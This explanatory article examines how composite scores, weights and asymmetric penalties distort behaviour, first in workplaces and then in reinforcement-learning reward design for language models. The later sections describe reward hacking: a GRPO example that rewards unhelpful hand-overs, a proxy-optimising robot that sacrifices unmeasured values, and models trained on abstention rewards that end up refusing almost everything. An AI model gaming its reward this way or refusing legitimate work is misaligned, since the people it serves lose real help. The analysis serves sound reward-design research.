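# Distorted behaviour under composite targets with conflicting weights and heavy penalties

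## How several measures become one target

A composite target is a single score used to judge a person, an organisation or a machine-learning system, built from several measured quantities called indicators. Hospitals, schools and sales teams work under such scores, and so do countries. By 2006 one reviewer could cite more than 160 composite indicators of country performance, according to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008). AI developers also use composite targets when they train a model on the sum of several scores for each output. This sum is called a composite reward.

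A single number makes comparison easy, but people judged by a score work towards the score. Distortion is any difference between the behaviour the score rewards and the behaviour its designer wants. Managers and economists have studied it for decades, and the question for AI is whether the same failures recur when a model is trained on a score.

The classic statement of the problem is *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, an essay from 1975 that Kerr (1995) later updated. Kerr starts from the observation that most organisms find out which activities bring rewards and then do them, or pretend to, often to the near exclusion of everything else. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and may have good reason to reward one while hoping for the other.

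The general worry is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Marilyn Strathern worded it this way in 1997, according to FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*. Goodhart's own sentence, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was about statistical regularities that tend to collapse once someone uses them for control.

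### A support desk

Take a customer-support desk whose manager wants quick answers and good ones. Every day she records two indicators for each adviser. Speed is the number of tickets (customer problems) that the adviser closes. Care is a grade out of ten that a reviewer gives to a sample of the adviser's replies. She also deducts points for each complaint:

score = (tickets − 10) + 10 × (grade − 5) − 3 × complaints

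A ticket that ends in a complaint does not count as closed. An adviser may also pass a ticket to someone else, which scores zero whether or not the ticket ends in a complaint. The general term for this is abstention.

An adviser who closes 30 tickets with a grade of 8 and no complaints gets 50 points (20 + 30). A colleague who closes 53 with a grade of 6 and one complaint also gets 50 (43 + 10 − 3). The manager may not think these days were equally good.

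Two indicators conflict when raising one lowers the other. Here the conflict comes from the work itself, because an adviser who handles 30 tickets in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each, and one who handles 54 has about nine. A new adviser who is still learning the product, however, gets faster and better at the same time, and has to choose between speed and care only once learning stops improving both.

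### The decisions behind the formula

The OECD handbook, written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, sets out ten steps for building an index, from a theoretical framework to the presentation of results. It covers country rankings, but the desk's manager has faced most of the same choices.

The manager first decides what to count. The OECD advises starting from what one wants to measure rather than from the data that exist, but it allows proxies, or stand-in measures, where the wanted data are missing. The care grade is a proxy. She wants customers' problems to be solved, but the grade records only a reviewer's opinion of some of the replies.

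Tickets and grades come in different units, so she had to put them on a common scale. She used min-max rescaling, (x − min) / (max − min), which turns each indicator into a number between 0 and 1. She set the ends of the scales at 10 and 60 tickets and at grades of 5 and 10, and gave each rescaled indicator 50 points. A common alternative is the z-score, which subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the average). According to the OECD, extreme values have more influence under z-scores, while min-max rescaling can widen the range of an indicator whose values all lie close together.

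The choice of end points can change the ranking even when the weights stay the same. With the weights still at half and half, if the manager had run the grade scale from 0 to 10, a grade point would be worth 5 points instead of 10. The careful adviser would then score 60 and the fast one 70, instead of tying.

Those halves are the nominal weights, the ones the designer writes down. The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements" and observes that most composite indicators weight everything equally, which can hide the lack of any basis for the choice. Equal weights also hide double counting. If the manager added a second measure of speed, such as minutes to the first reply, and weighted all three measures equally, speed would make up two thirds of the score. Some designers let a panel set the weights. In one method, each expert divides a fixed number of points among the indicators, which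 the OECD thinks is workable for at most ten or twelve indicators. For its own fiscal advocacy index, the OECD had an expert group advise on both the variables and the weights.

Next comes the rule for combining the indicators, and here the weights acquire a meaning that designers often miss. Munda and Nardo (2005), in *Constructing Consistent Composite Indicators*, ask how much of one indicator, r, would make up for the loss of one unit of another, j, and leave the total unchanged. For a weighted sum the answer is

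$$S_{jr} = \frac{w_j}{w_r}$$

where the w's are the weights. This is the exchange rate between the two indicators, and in a sum it is the same at every level. At the desk a grade point is worth ten tickets, whether the adviser is slipping from 9 to 8 or from 6 to 5. On the 0-to-10 grade scale it would be worth five.

Munda and Nardo conclude that the usual practice is inconsistent. Designers choose weights to express each indicator's importance, which does not depend on units. Adding the weighted indicators turns these weights into rates of exchange that depend on the units and ranges of measurement. Their example is an index in which 100 million euros of national income offsets the loss of one percentage point of protected species. Someone who switches to income per head has to change the weight on income, or the index will imply a quite different trade-off.

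A designer who doesn't want a strong result on one indicator to make up for a weak result on another can multiply them instead of adding. The geometric mean of two indicators is the square root of their product. A weak result on either one lowers this score more than it would lower a simple average, and a zero on either one makes the score zero. The careful adviser has rescaled values of 0.4 for speed and 0.6 for care, which gives 49 points out of 100. The fast adviser has 0.86 and 0.2, which gives 41 points before the complaint is counted.

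The last decisions concern thresholds and penalties. The penalty ratio, λ, is the penalty for a failure divided by the reward for a success. An adviser at the desk loses three points for a complaint and gains one for a clean ticket, so λ = 3. Any rule with λ above one has an asymmetric penalty. A gate is a condition that an adviser must meet before other indicators count. For example, the manager might award no points for speed on a day when the grade falls below 6. A veto is a gate that cancels the entire score, for example after a leak of customer data.

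A threshold discards information about how far a score is from the line. In an OECD example, an index counts countries as "above average" once they are 20 per cent over the mean, so a country 25 per cent over gets the same mark as one 300 per cent over. Likewise, under a gate at 6, an adviser who improves from 3 to 5 still gets nothing for speed.

### Weights, gaps and penalties

Suppose customers start getting worse help after the manager introduces her score. One possible cause is that she chose the wrong weights. She might want 20 extra tickets to make up for a lost grade point, for example, while the formula requires only ten. Advisers who follow the formula would then give care half the weight she thinks it deserves, and she could fix this by changing the weights.

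A composite can also lack an indicator for something that matters. Nobody records whether the fault comes back a month later or whether an experienced adviser helps a new one, so no choice of weights on speed and care will directly reward either. The OECD lists the neglect of hard-to-measure dimensions among the dangers of composite indicators. The remedy is a new measurement, which may be expensive or impossible.

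The penalty can also do damage when the weights and indicators are sound. With λ = 3 and no points lost for passing a ticket on, an adviser gains by passing on any ticket with less than a 75% chance of going well, and the customers with the hardest problems get passed from one adviser to another. Passing on doubtful tickets may be what the manager wants if a complaint costs the firm as much as three clean tickets bring in. The penalty distorts behaviour when it is larger than the harm a complaint does, or when passing a ticket on costs the firm money but doesn't lower the adviser's score.

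It matters which of these problems is present, because a remedy for one can make another worse. If replies are careless because care has too low a weight, a manager who responds by increasing the deduction for complaints may get fewer complaints but a longer queue of tickets that nobody will take.

### Training a model on a score

A language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, by assigning a probability to every possible next token and sampling one. The rule that sets these probabilities is the policy, written π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. In reinforcement learning, the training program gives the model a prompt, samples one or more outputs, computes a reward for each, and changes θ so that outputs with higher rewards become more likely. The reward formula need not appear in the prompt, since it affects the model only through these changes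 to θ.

The rewards can come from a second model fitted to people's choices between pairs of answers, from an AI judge, or from a program such as a test of whether code runs. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat all of these as proxies for an objective that nobody can observe directly. They call a reward misspecified when it does not rank outputs in the same order as the true objective. A composite reward adds several such components, and developers who build one face all the decisions the desk manager made, from the choice of components to the size of the penalties.

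Training usually includes a term that holds the policy near its starting point. Wang and colleagues give the standard objective, in which x is a prompt and y an output:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first part is the average reward. The second is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model π_ref, usually a copy of the model from before this stage of training. It is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours outputs that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β acts as another weight in the composite target, setting how much extra reward offsets a given departure from the reference.

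Developers differ on whether to keep the term. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training a model to solve mathematics problems, keeps it and sets β at 0.04. Its iterative variant replaces the reference with the current policy at the start of each round. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) leaves the term out for simplicity and to save memory. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) keeps it and uses the frozen initial model as the reference.

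A raw reward of 2 means little until one knows what else the model could have got on the same prompt. An older method, PPO (proximal policy optimisation), trains another model of similar size to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimisation or GRPO. For each question it samples a group of outputs, 64 in that paper's experiments, and judges each output against the others:

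$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here G is the number of outputs in the group, r_i is the reward of output i, and A_i is its advantage. The formula is the z-score again, applied to the answers to a single prompt. Outputs with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The update caps the credit it gives for changing an output's probability, which discourages any one batch from changing the policy too much. GRPO subtracts the KL term separately, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, so the term is not part of the rewards that the formula compares.

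In the next example, an automated assistant works on the support desk. A reply earns 2 points for a fix that works and 2 for being short, and loses 6 for a wrong fix, so λ is again 3. The assistant can also hand the customer over to a person, which earns no points for the fix and loses none. Four sampled replies to one customer might score as follows.

| Reply | Fix | Brevity | Penalty | Reward | Minus the mean | Advantage |
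|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working fix, short | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 | +3 | +1.00 |
| Working fix, long | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Hand-over, short | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | +1 | +0.33 |
| Wrong fix, short | 0 | 2 | −6 | −4 | −5 | −1.67 |

The mean reward is 1. The squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1 and 25, which average 9, so the standard deviation is 3.

The hand-over solves nothing, but it gets as much credit as the long reply that works, so training makes it more likely. This happens because the penalty on the wrong fix lowers the group's mean. Without the penalty, the four rewards would be 4, 2, 2 and 2, the mean would be 2.5, and the hand-over would have a negative advantage. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change the advantages, because the mean and the standard deviation would grow by the same factor. If all four replies earned the same reward, every distance from the mean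 would be zero, and the policy would learn nothing about which reply to prefer, even if all four were wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* makes this last point about reward design in general.

*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) describes how ordinary GRPO adds up the reward components for each output before normalising the total. Dividing the total by its standard deviation does not balance the components against each other, so a component whose values vary widely within a group can have an effective weight (its actual influence on the score) far above its nominal weight.

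## Theory of weights: which behaviour a weighted score pays for

Economists study the support desk's situation as a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the manager) wants work done, an agent (the adviser) decides how to do it, and the principal can base pay only on what she can measure. In older models the agent had a single task, so pay affected only how hard the agent worked. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) gives the agent several tasks, so pay also shifts the agent's attention from one task to another.

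### Paying for the measurable task

Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder. Opponents thought that teachers would drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, and that a fixed salary would do less harm.

The agent in the model chooses how much effort to put into each task, and effort has a personal cost. The principal sees a noisy signal of some of the efforts and pays a fixed sum plus a rate α for each unit of the signal. The agent picks the efforts that maximise pay minus their cost. The principal anticipates this and sets the rates to maximise the benefit of the work minus both the agent's cost and a charge for risk, since a risk-averse agent dislikes pay that depends on luck.

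Suppose the desk's manager can measure speed but has no measure of care at all. The best rate of pay for speed is then

$$\alpha_1 = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,C_{12}/C_{22}}{1 + r\sigma_1^2\left(C_{11} - C_{12}^2/C_{22}\right)}$$

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the firm of a little more effort on speed and on care. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each kind of work gets more tiring as the adviser does more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much more tiring care becomes as the adviser works more on speed. The adviser's risk aversion is r, and σ₁² is the noise in the measure of speed.

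The ratio C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of care an adviser gives up for each extra unit of speed. Say a unit of speed is worth 1 to the firm, a unit of care 3, and each extra unit of speed displaces 0.2 units of care. The firm gains 1 and loses 0.6, so the best rate for speed is 0.4, even if the measure is perfect and advisers don't mind risk. If each unit of speed displaces a third of a unit of care, the best rate is zero. If it displaces more, the manager would do best to charge advisers for closing tickets. When the two kinds of work make each other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the best rate rises.

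The formula applies only if advisers take some care without being paid for it. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people are content to work up to some limit and need incentives only beyond it. For their strongest result, they also assume that an hour of work is equally tiring whatever the task. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a builder finishes on time but not the builder's courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done with neither courtesy nor attention to detail is worthless to the homeowner. Any bonus for finishing on time leads the builder to put all effort into speed. The best contract therefore pays a fixed price, even when the builder is indifferent to risk.

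Holmstrom and Milgrom point to patterns that fit their theory, such as how fast-food chains pay the people who run their stores. Franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales, while managers of company-owned stores typically get no bonus on sales or profits. The franchisee also owns the store's future value, which is hard to measure, and so has a reason to look after it that a salaried manager with a strong sales bonus would lack. However, firms choose these arrangements themselves, so other differences between the stores might explain the pattern.

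The model has other remedies besides weak incentive pay. The principal can restrict the activities that compete for the agent's attention, or put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The desk's manager could pay one team per ticket for routine questions and put a second team on salary for the difficult ones.

### The angle between the score and the goal

A simpler model leaves out competition between tasks and covers only the weights. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, give a short version in which everyone is risk-neutral.

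Let a₁ and a₂ be an adviser's effort on speed and care. Their value to the firm is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, and they add g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ to the score. The adviser receives a salary plus b for each point of the score. The best bonus rate is

$$b^* = \frac{|f|}{|g|}\cos\theta, \qquad \cos\theta = \frac{f_1g_1 + f_2g_2}{|f|\,|g|}$$

where |f| is the length of the vector f (the square root of f₁² + f₂²) and θ is the angle between f and g. The cosine is 1 when the score and the firm's interests point in the same direction, and 0 when they are at right angles. The length of g does no harm, because a manager who doubles every weight can halve the bonus rate. No bonus rate can correct the direction.

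At the desk, let a unit of effort on care be worth three times as much as a unit on speed, so that f = (1, 3). Let effort cost the adviser (a₁² + a₂²)/2, so that each further unit is more tiring than the last. The surplus, which is the value of the work minus this cost, is highest at one unit of speed and three of care, where the work is worth 10 and costs 5.

An adviser paid at bonus rate b chooses efforts b × g, so the weights determine the proportions of the work and the bonus rate scales the total. The table shows the result under the best bonus rate for each set of weights.

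| Weights (speed, care) | cos θ | Best bonus rate | Effort (speed, care) | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 0.66 | 2.76 | 1.93, 0.83 | 2.2 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.89 | 4.00 | 2.00, 2.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.25, 0.75 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00, 3.00 | 5.0 |

*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that the surplus equals cos²θ times the best possible surplus. A moderate error in the weights therefore does little damage. Equal weights, for example, understate the relative value of care by a factor of three but lose only a fifth of the surplus. The loss grows quickly as the error increases, and weights of 0.9 and 0.1 leave a surplus of only 0.9 out of a possible 5.

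The model also explains why a distorted score calls for a weak bonus. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, an adviser on twice the best bonus rate works so hard in the wrong proportions that the cost of the effort equals its value, leaving no surplus. Any higher rate makes the surplus negative.

The cosine rule requires tasks to be equally tiring and not to affect each other. If speed and care compete a little, so that 0.2 × a₁a₂ is added to the cost of effort, weights of 0.7 and 0.3 give 29% of the best possible surplus, while the rule predicts 44%. In Budde's example, the tasks help each other, and the principal values only the first task but the measure counts both equally. The rule predicts half of the best surplus, but the true figure is three quarters, because even the ideal plan includes some work on the second task.

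A manager has reason to choose weights that look wrong when performance is measured noisily. For independent tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's best rate for each one is its value divided by 1 + rCσ², where C is how quickly that task gets more tiring. Suppose care is worth 3 and speed is worth 1. If rCσ² is 2 for care, because reviewers' grades are erratic, and 0 for speed, the best rate is 1 for both. *misaligned agents* (2026) studies managers who allocate a company's resources. The best contracts give more weight to what the company measures well, so these managers put too many resources there, but a higher weight on the poorly measured dimension would encourage gaming. The paper proposes offsetting the bias through the choice of manager.

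### Behaviour that no weights will produce

Advisers in the last model did some of each task even under lopsided weights, because each task became more tiring the more they did of it. Suppose instead that an adviser has a fixed eight hours, and each hour adds 0.7 points to the score if spent on speed and 0.3 if spent on care. A full day of speed scores 5.6 points, a full day of care scores 2.4 and an even split scores 4, so the adviser spends all eight hours on speed.

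With weights of 0.51 on speed and 0.49 on care, the adviser spends the whole day on speed, and swapping the weights moves the whole day to care. The adviser has no preference only when the weights are exactly equal, and the manager can then ask for any split. This is why, when effort is interchangeable between tasks, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model requires equal pay for both, and zero pay for both when one can't be measured. Diminishing returns would solve the problem, because if the first hour of care raised the grade more than the fifth did, a small change in the weights would move only a small part of the day.

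A weighted sum can also fail to favour balanced behaviour when an agent chooses between a few fixed options. Take three ways of handling a ticket, with results for speed and care of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45). If speed has weight w and care has weight 1 − w, the options score w, 1 − w and 0.45. Either w or 1 − w is at least 0.5, so the balanced option never wins. If its results were (0.55, 0.55), it would win, but only for values of w between 0.45 and 0.55.

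The balanced option loses because an adviser who alternates between the two extremes averages 0.5 on each indicator. If the manager cares only about monthly totals, alternation is better and the weighted sum ranks the options correctly. But if every customer needs both speed and care, alternation fails all of them, because each answer scores zero on one or the other. Scoring each ticket by the geometric mean would favour the balanced option, which would get 0.45 while both extremes would get 0. A gate requiring at least 0.4 on both indicators for each ticket would also favour it.

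Even a small weight can determine an agent's behaviour if the agent can collect the reward repeatedly. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses an agent that passes through an intermediate state on the way to its goal. Reaching the goal earns a large reward, M, but the agent must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state before trying again. The designer mistakenly adds a reward of M/20 for being in the intermediate state. When M is large and the return journey is slow enough, the policy with the highest average reward stays in the intermediate state and never reaches the goal. An adviser who earned a point for every progress update might likewise keep a ticket open to post more of them.

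### Nominal and effective weights

Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, ask how much each indicator contributes to the differences between final scores. Their measure, the main effect, is the share of the score's variance that would disappear on average if everyone had the same value on that indicator. For uncorrelated indicators in a weighted sum it is

$$S_i = \frac{w_i^2\sigma_i^2}{\sum_h w_h^2\sigma_h^2}$$

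where w is the nominal weight and σ the standard deviation. Take two uncorrelated indicators with equal weights and standard deviations of 10 and 2. Their variances are 100 and 4, so the first supplies 96% of the variance of the score and the second 4%. The designer declared them equally important, but the second hardly affects who comes out on top.

Paruolo and colleagues describe a university dean who weights publications, teaching and administration equally. If the three are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1, publications supply seven ninths of the total's variance. (The paper gives 1/63 for each of the others, but its formula gives 1/9, and the shares must add up to one.) The dean can remove this imbalance by dividing each indicator by its standard deviation, but correlation can then create another. If teaching and administration have a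 correlation of 0.7 and publications are uncorrelated with both, the main effect is 0.66 for teaching and for administration and 0.23 for publications, so a researcher could fairly complain that teaching counts about three times as much as publications.

The same happens in published indices, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". In the *Times Higher Education Supplement*'s 2008 university ranking, the teacher-to-student ratio had a nominal weight of 20%, but only 9% of the total influence after rescaling the main effects to add up to one. The Sustainable Society Index gave two of its components equal weight, yet holding one constant would have removed about two thirds of the index's variance, and holding the other constant about a tenth. Some of its components were negatively correlated, so a country's gain on one tended to cancel its loss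 on another. In the 2009 Human Development Index, the nominal weights ran from 11% to 33%, but the four indicators were so strongly correlated that all had roughly equal influence.

They also looked for nominal weights that would give each indicator its declared importance. For four of the five indices they tried, the solution included negative weights, so a country or university would lose points by improving on those indicators. Only the Sustainable Society Index had a solution with positive weights.

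An effective weight describes how much a component separates the people or countries being compared, not how much any one of them would gain by changing. With equal weights, one more unit of speed adds as much to an adviser's score as one more unit of care, however much advisers differ on either. The spread between advisers matters to an adviser's choices if it reflects how far people can move. An adviser who can add ten units of speed but only two of care can gain five times as much from speed. In GRPO the spread matters directly, because the policy learns from differences between sampled outputs.

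### Leaving something out of the score

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model an AI system, the "robot", that optimises a score omitting something its designer values. The state of the world has L attributes, and the designer's utility rises with each one, but limited resources stop the robot from raising them all at once. The robot's score, or proxy, increases with some attributes and does not depend on the others, and the robot keeps raising this score as far as it can.

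If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. As long as an omitted attribute can still fall, the robot can increase its score by cutting that attribute and using the freed resources to raise a counted one. This isn't necessarily bad for the designer, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable or the gains may be worth the loss.

The main theorem says when it must be bad. For any level of utility, however low, the robot will eventually push the designer down to that level or below it, whatever increasing function of the counted attributes the designer chose, provided two conditions hold:

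- The states that are both feasible and at least as good as any given level form a closed and bounded set (mathematicians call such a set compact). Pushing the world far enough in any direction then makes it either impossible or worse than that level.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

The first condition is also necessary, because without it the guarantee fails for some proxy. Suppose utility is speed plus three times care, speed and care can add up to at most 10, and the robot's score counts only care. Each unit of speed the robot gives up allows one more unit of care, so utility rises by 2 each time, however much speed it has already given up. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, under two technical assumptions about the utility function and the resource limit, the condition holds if the benefit of moving more resources into an attribute keeps shrinking towards zero.

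The example is a content recommendation system. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. The score counts only revenue and engagement.

Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, giving a utility of 16. As it shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the two attributes the score counts, utility rises to 20, where all four attributes are at 5. It then falls to about 14, with revenue and engagement at 7.1 and the other two at zero. A designer who checked only while utility was rising would conclude that the score worked. The loss stops there because the resource limit applies to squared values, so negative values use up resources too. In the theorem, cutting an omitted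 attribute always frees resources, so the loss has no such stopping point.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two changes to the set-up would help. If the robot leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, a suitable proxy rises only when utility does. Alternatively, the designer can keep replacing the proxy, each time counting the attributes that matter most in the current state. This guarantees gains for a while if the robot moves slowly and never destroys resources without using them. Without that last assumption, the designer's safest choice is to turn the robot off at once. Combining both changes leads to the best possible state, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect it to remain difficult for the robot to hold steady a large set of attributes that nobody has listed.

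*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the paper among works on limiting optimisation as a safeguard. The theorem assumes a robot that never stops optimising, but the KL term in a model's training can stop optimisation. The strength of the term determines whether this happens before or after utility starts to fall.

### When added measures remove the distortion

The literature on the balanced scorecard offers a more favourable result. Robert Kaplan and David Norton proposed the scorecard in 1992 as a set of financial and non-financial measures for putting a company's strategy into practice. They were wary of turning it into a weighted sum, because managers could then earn large bonuses for doing very well on a few objectives while falling short on the rest. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, finds no theoretical support for this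 worry, as long as the measures and the weights are right.

Budde starts from a 1994 model by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, in which the principal has several measures and each may respond to several tasks. The best weights bring the combined measure as close as possible to the principal's goal, by the same calculation as a least-squares regression. Budde calls a set of measures balanced if any change in the agent's effort that moves one measure also moves another measure or the principal's goal. With balanced measures and the best weights, the agent chooses exactly the efforts the principal wants.

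To see how an extra measure can help, suppose that advisers at the desk can also polish their replies with stock phrases, which please the reviewer but don't help the customer. Each unit of care or polish raises the grade by one unit. The values of speed, care and polish to the firm are now (1, 3, 0), and the cost of effort is still half the squared length of the effort vector.

If the manager can measure only tickets and grades, she does best by paying 1 for each unit of speed and 1.5 for each unit of the grade. Advisers respond with 1 unit of speed, 1.5 of care and 1.5 of polish, and the surplus is 2.75. If she can also count stock phrases, she can pay 3 for each unit of the grade and deduct 3 for each unit of polish. Polish then earns nothing, so advisers put 3 units into care, and the surplus reaches the full 5.

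This result assumes that everyone is risk-neutral, that value and measures are linear in effort, and that effort has the simple quadratic cost used in the desk example. It also requires measures that the principal can write into a contract and a court could verify. Budde proves that if no measure merely repeats information in the others, an explicit contract must use all of them to reach the ideal efforts. In the desk example, a manager who could count stock phrases but not prove the count would be back at 2.75.

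A principal could promise a discretionary bonus for performance she sees but can't prove. The promise is credible only if she values the future relationship enough to keep it. Budde notes that discretion doesn't guarantee balance, since a financial-services company in one field study put most of the weight on financial measures. New measures also cost money. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) compares a principal who invests in producing them herself with one who delegates this to a supervisor, and finds delegation better when the free measures are distorted enough.

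Budde's scorecard can reach the ideal with fewer measures than tasks, while any omission can be ruinous in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. One reason is that a scorecard measure can respond to several tasks, so a task needs no measure of its own, whereas the robot's score does not respond to an omitted attribute. The other is that an adviser stops when more effort is no longer worth the bonus, and the manager sets the bonus accordingly. Effort has no downside for the robot, so it stops only when it runs out of resources. A manager or developer who adds an indicator therefore has to check whether anything valuable can still fall without changing the score, and how far the agent would push it down.

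## Theory of penalties: what changes when failures cost more than successes earn

The scores in the last section were mostly linear, so a unit gained on an indicator added as many points as a unit lost subtracted. Under the support desk's rule on complaints, an adviser gains one point for a clean ticket but loses three for a complaint. Advisers' choices then depend on how likely each outcome is, and they may turn work away or hold something in reserve even when every weight is right.

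### Which cases are worth taking

Let q be the chance that a ticket goes well. An adviser who takes it gains 1 point with probability q and loses λ points with probability 1 − q, so the expected score is

$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

Passing the ticket on scores zero. Taking it therefore pays only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The threshold is 0.5 when λ = 1, 0.75 when λ = 3 and 0.9 when λ = 9. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) calls it Chow's threshold. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) credits Chow with deriving the best rule for a fixed cost of abstaining in 1957. Chow's *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) later described how error and refusal rates are related in a pattern-recognition system that follows the best rule.

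India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT have deducted marks for wrong answers, as Kalai and colleagues (2025) mention in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose the same for tests of language models. Each question would include an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident, and a mistake would lose t/(1 − t) points, which is the threshold formula solved for λ. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) With no penalty, the threshold is zero and a guess is never worse than "I don't know". When the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a correct answer, the threshold stays at 0.5 however hard the questions are, as Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *TIAR*.

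A more general version of the rule allows for any score on the three outcomes. Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, relate the threshold to the ratio

$$\frac{c_{\text{refuse}} - c_{\text{right}}}{c_{\text{wrong}} - c_{\text{right}}}$$

Each c is the cost of the outcome named beside it, with gains counted as negative costs. This ratio is the highest chance of error worth accepting. At the desk, refusing costs 0, being right costs −1 and being wrong costs 3, so the ratio is 1/4 and an adviser should accept at most a 25% chance of a complaint.

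Multiplying all three scores by the same factor leaves the ratio, and therefore the threshold, unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) uses this to keep a model's rewards within bounds during training. A correct answer that earns 0.25 and a mistake that loses 0.75 give the same threshold as +1 and −3. Changing only the score for passing a ticket on moves the threshold. If the manager deducted one point for each hand-over and kept the penalty for complaints at three, the ratio would be 2/4 and the threshold would fall to 0.5. A penalty ratio of 3 is therefore a strong deterrent only because passing a ticket on loses no points.

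Now suppose a complaint harms the firm as much as a clean ticket benefits it. A ticket with a 0.7 chance of success has a true value of 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. Its expected score at λ = 3 is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the adviser refuses it. The same happens to every ticket with a chance of success between 0.5 and 0.75.

The total loss depends on how many tickets fall in that range. In the next table, 100 tickets have chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each clean ticket is worth +1 to the firm and each complaint −1.

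| λ | Threshold | Tickets taken | Success rate on those taken | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50 | 75% | 25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 25 | 87.5% | 18.75 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 10 | 95% | 9 |

Some penalty is useful here, since advisers who take everything create no value. Above λ = 1, however, the success rate keeps rising while the value of the work falls. A manager who looked only at the success rate would think λ = 9 was the best setting.

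She might prefer to avoid penalties, because it is hard to assign a value to a hand-over. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) describes this difficulty for cases where the harm from errors and the harm from refusals are measured in different units. It studies two alternatives. One takes as many cases as possible while keeping the average loss on them below a limit, and the other minimises that loss while taking at least a given share of cases. Like an explicit penalty, both lead to a rule of accepting a case when its expected loss is below a cut-off. In the table, an adviser who takes as many tickets as possible under a 12.5% limit on complaints will refuse the same tickets as one who faces λ = 3.

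This assumes that the agent knows q. Guan and colleagues point out that exact probabilities are impossible to obtain in practice, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimates contain errors. An adviser who believes that a ticket has an 80% chance of success when the true figure is 65% will take it at λ = 3 and lose 0.4 points on average. The threshold describes the best choice, but a system may not learn to follow it. Che and colleagues report that training on such a rule can lead a model to refuse almost everything.

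### Safety margins

The same fraction applies when an agent chooses a quantity. Each morning the desk's manager decides how many tickets to staff for. Demand follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Each ticket beyond the desk's capacity takes λ points off her own score, and each unused place takes off 1.

One more place saves λ points if demand exceeds the current capacity and costs one point if it doesn't. Let F be the chance that demand stays within capacity. Adding a place pays as long as λ(1 − F) is greater than F, so she should stop when

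$$F = \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

The best capacity is therefore the λ/(1+λ) quantile of demand, the level that demand stays below with that probability. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock before knowing the demand.

With λ = 1 she staffs for the average of 100 tickets. With λ = 3 she staffs for the 75% quantile, 106.7 tickets, which for a normal distribution lies 0.67 standard deviations above the mean. With λ = 9 she staffs for 112.8. The margin above the average is proportional to the forecast's uncertainty, so halving the forecast error would halve the margin.

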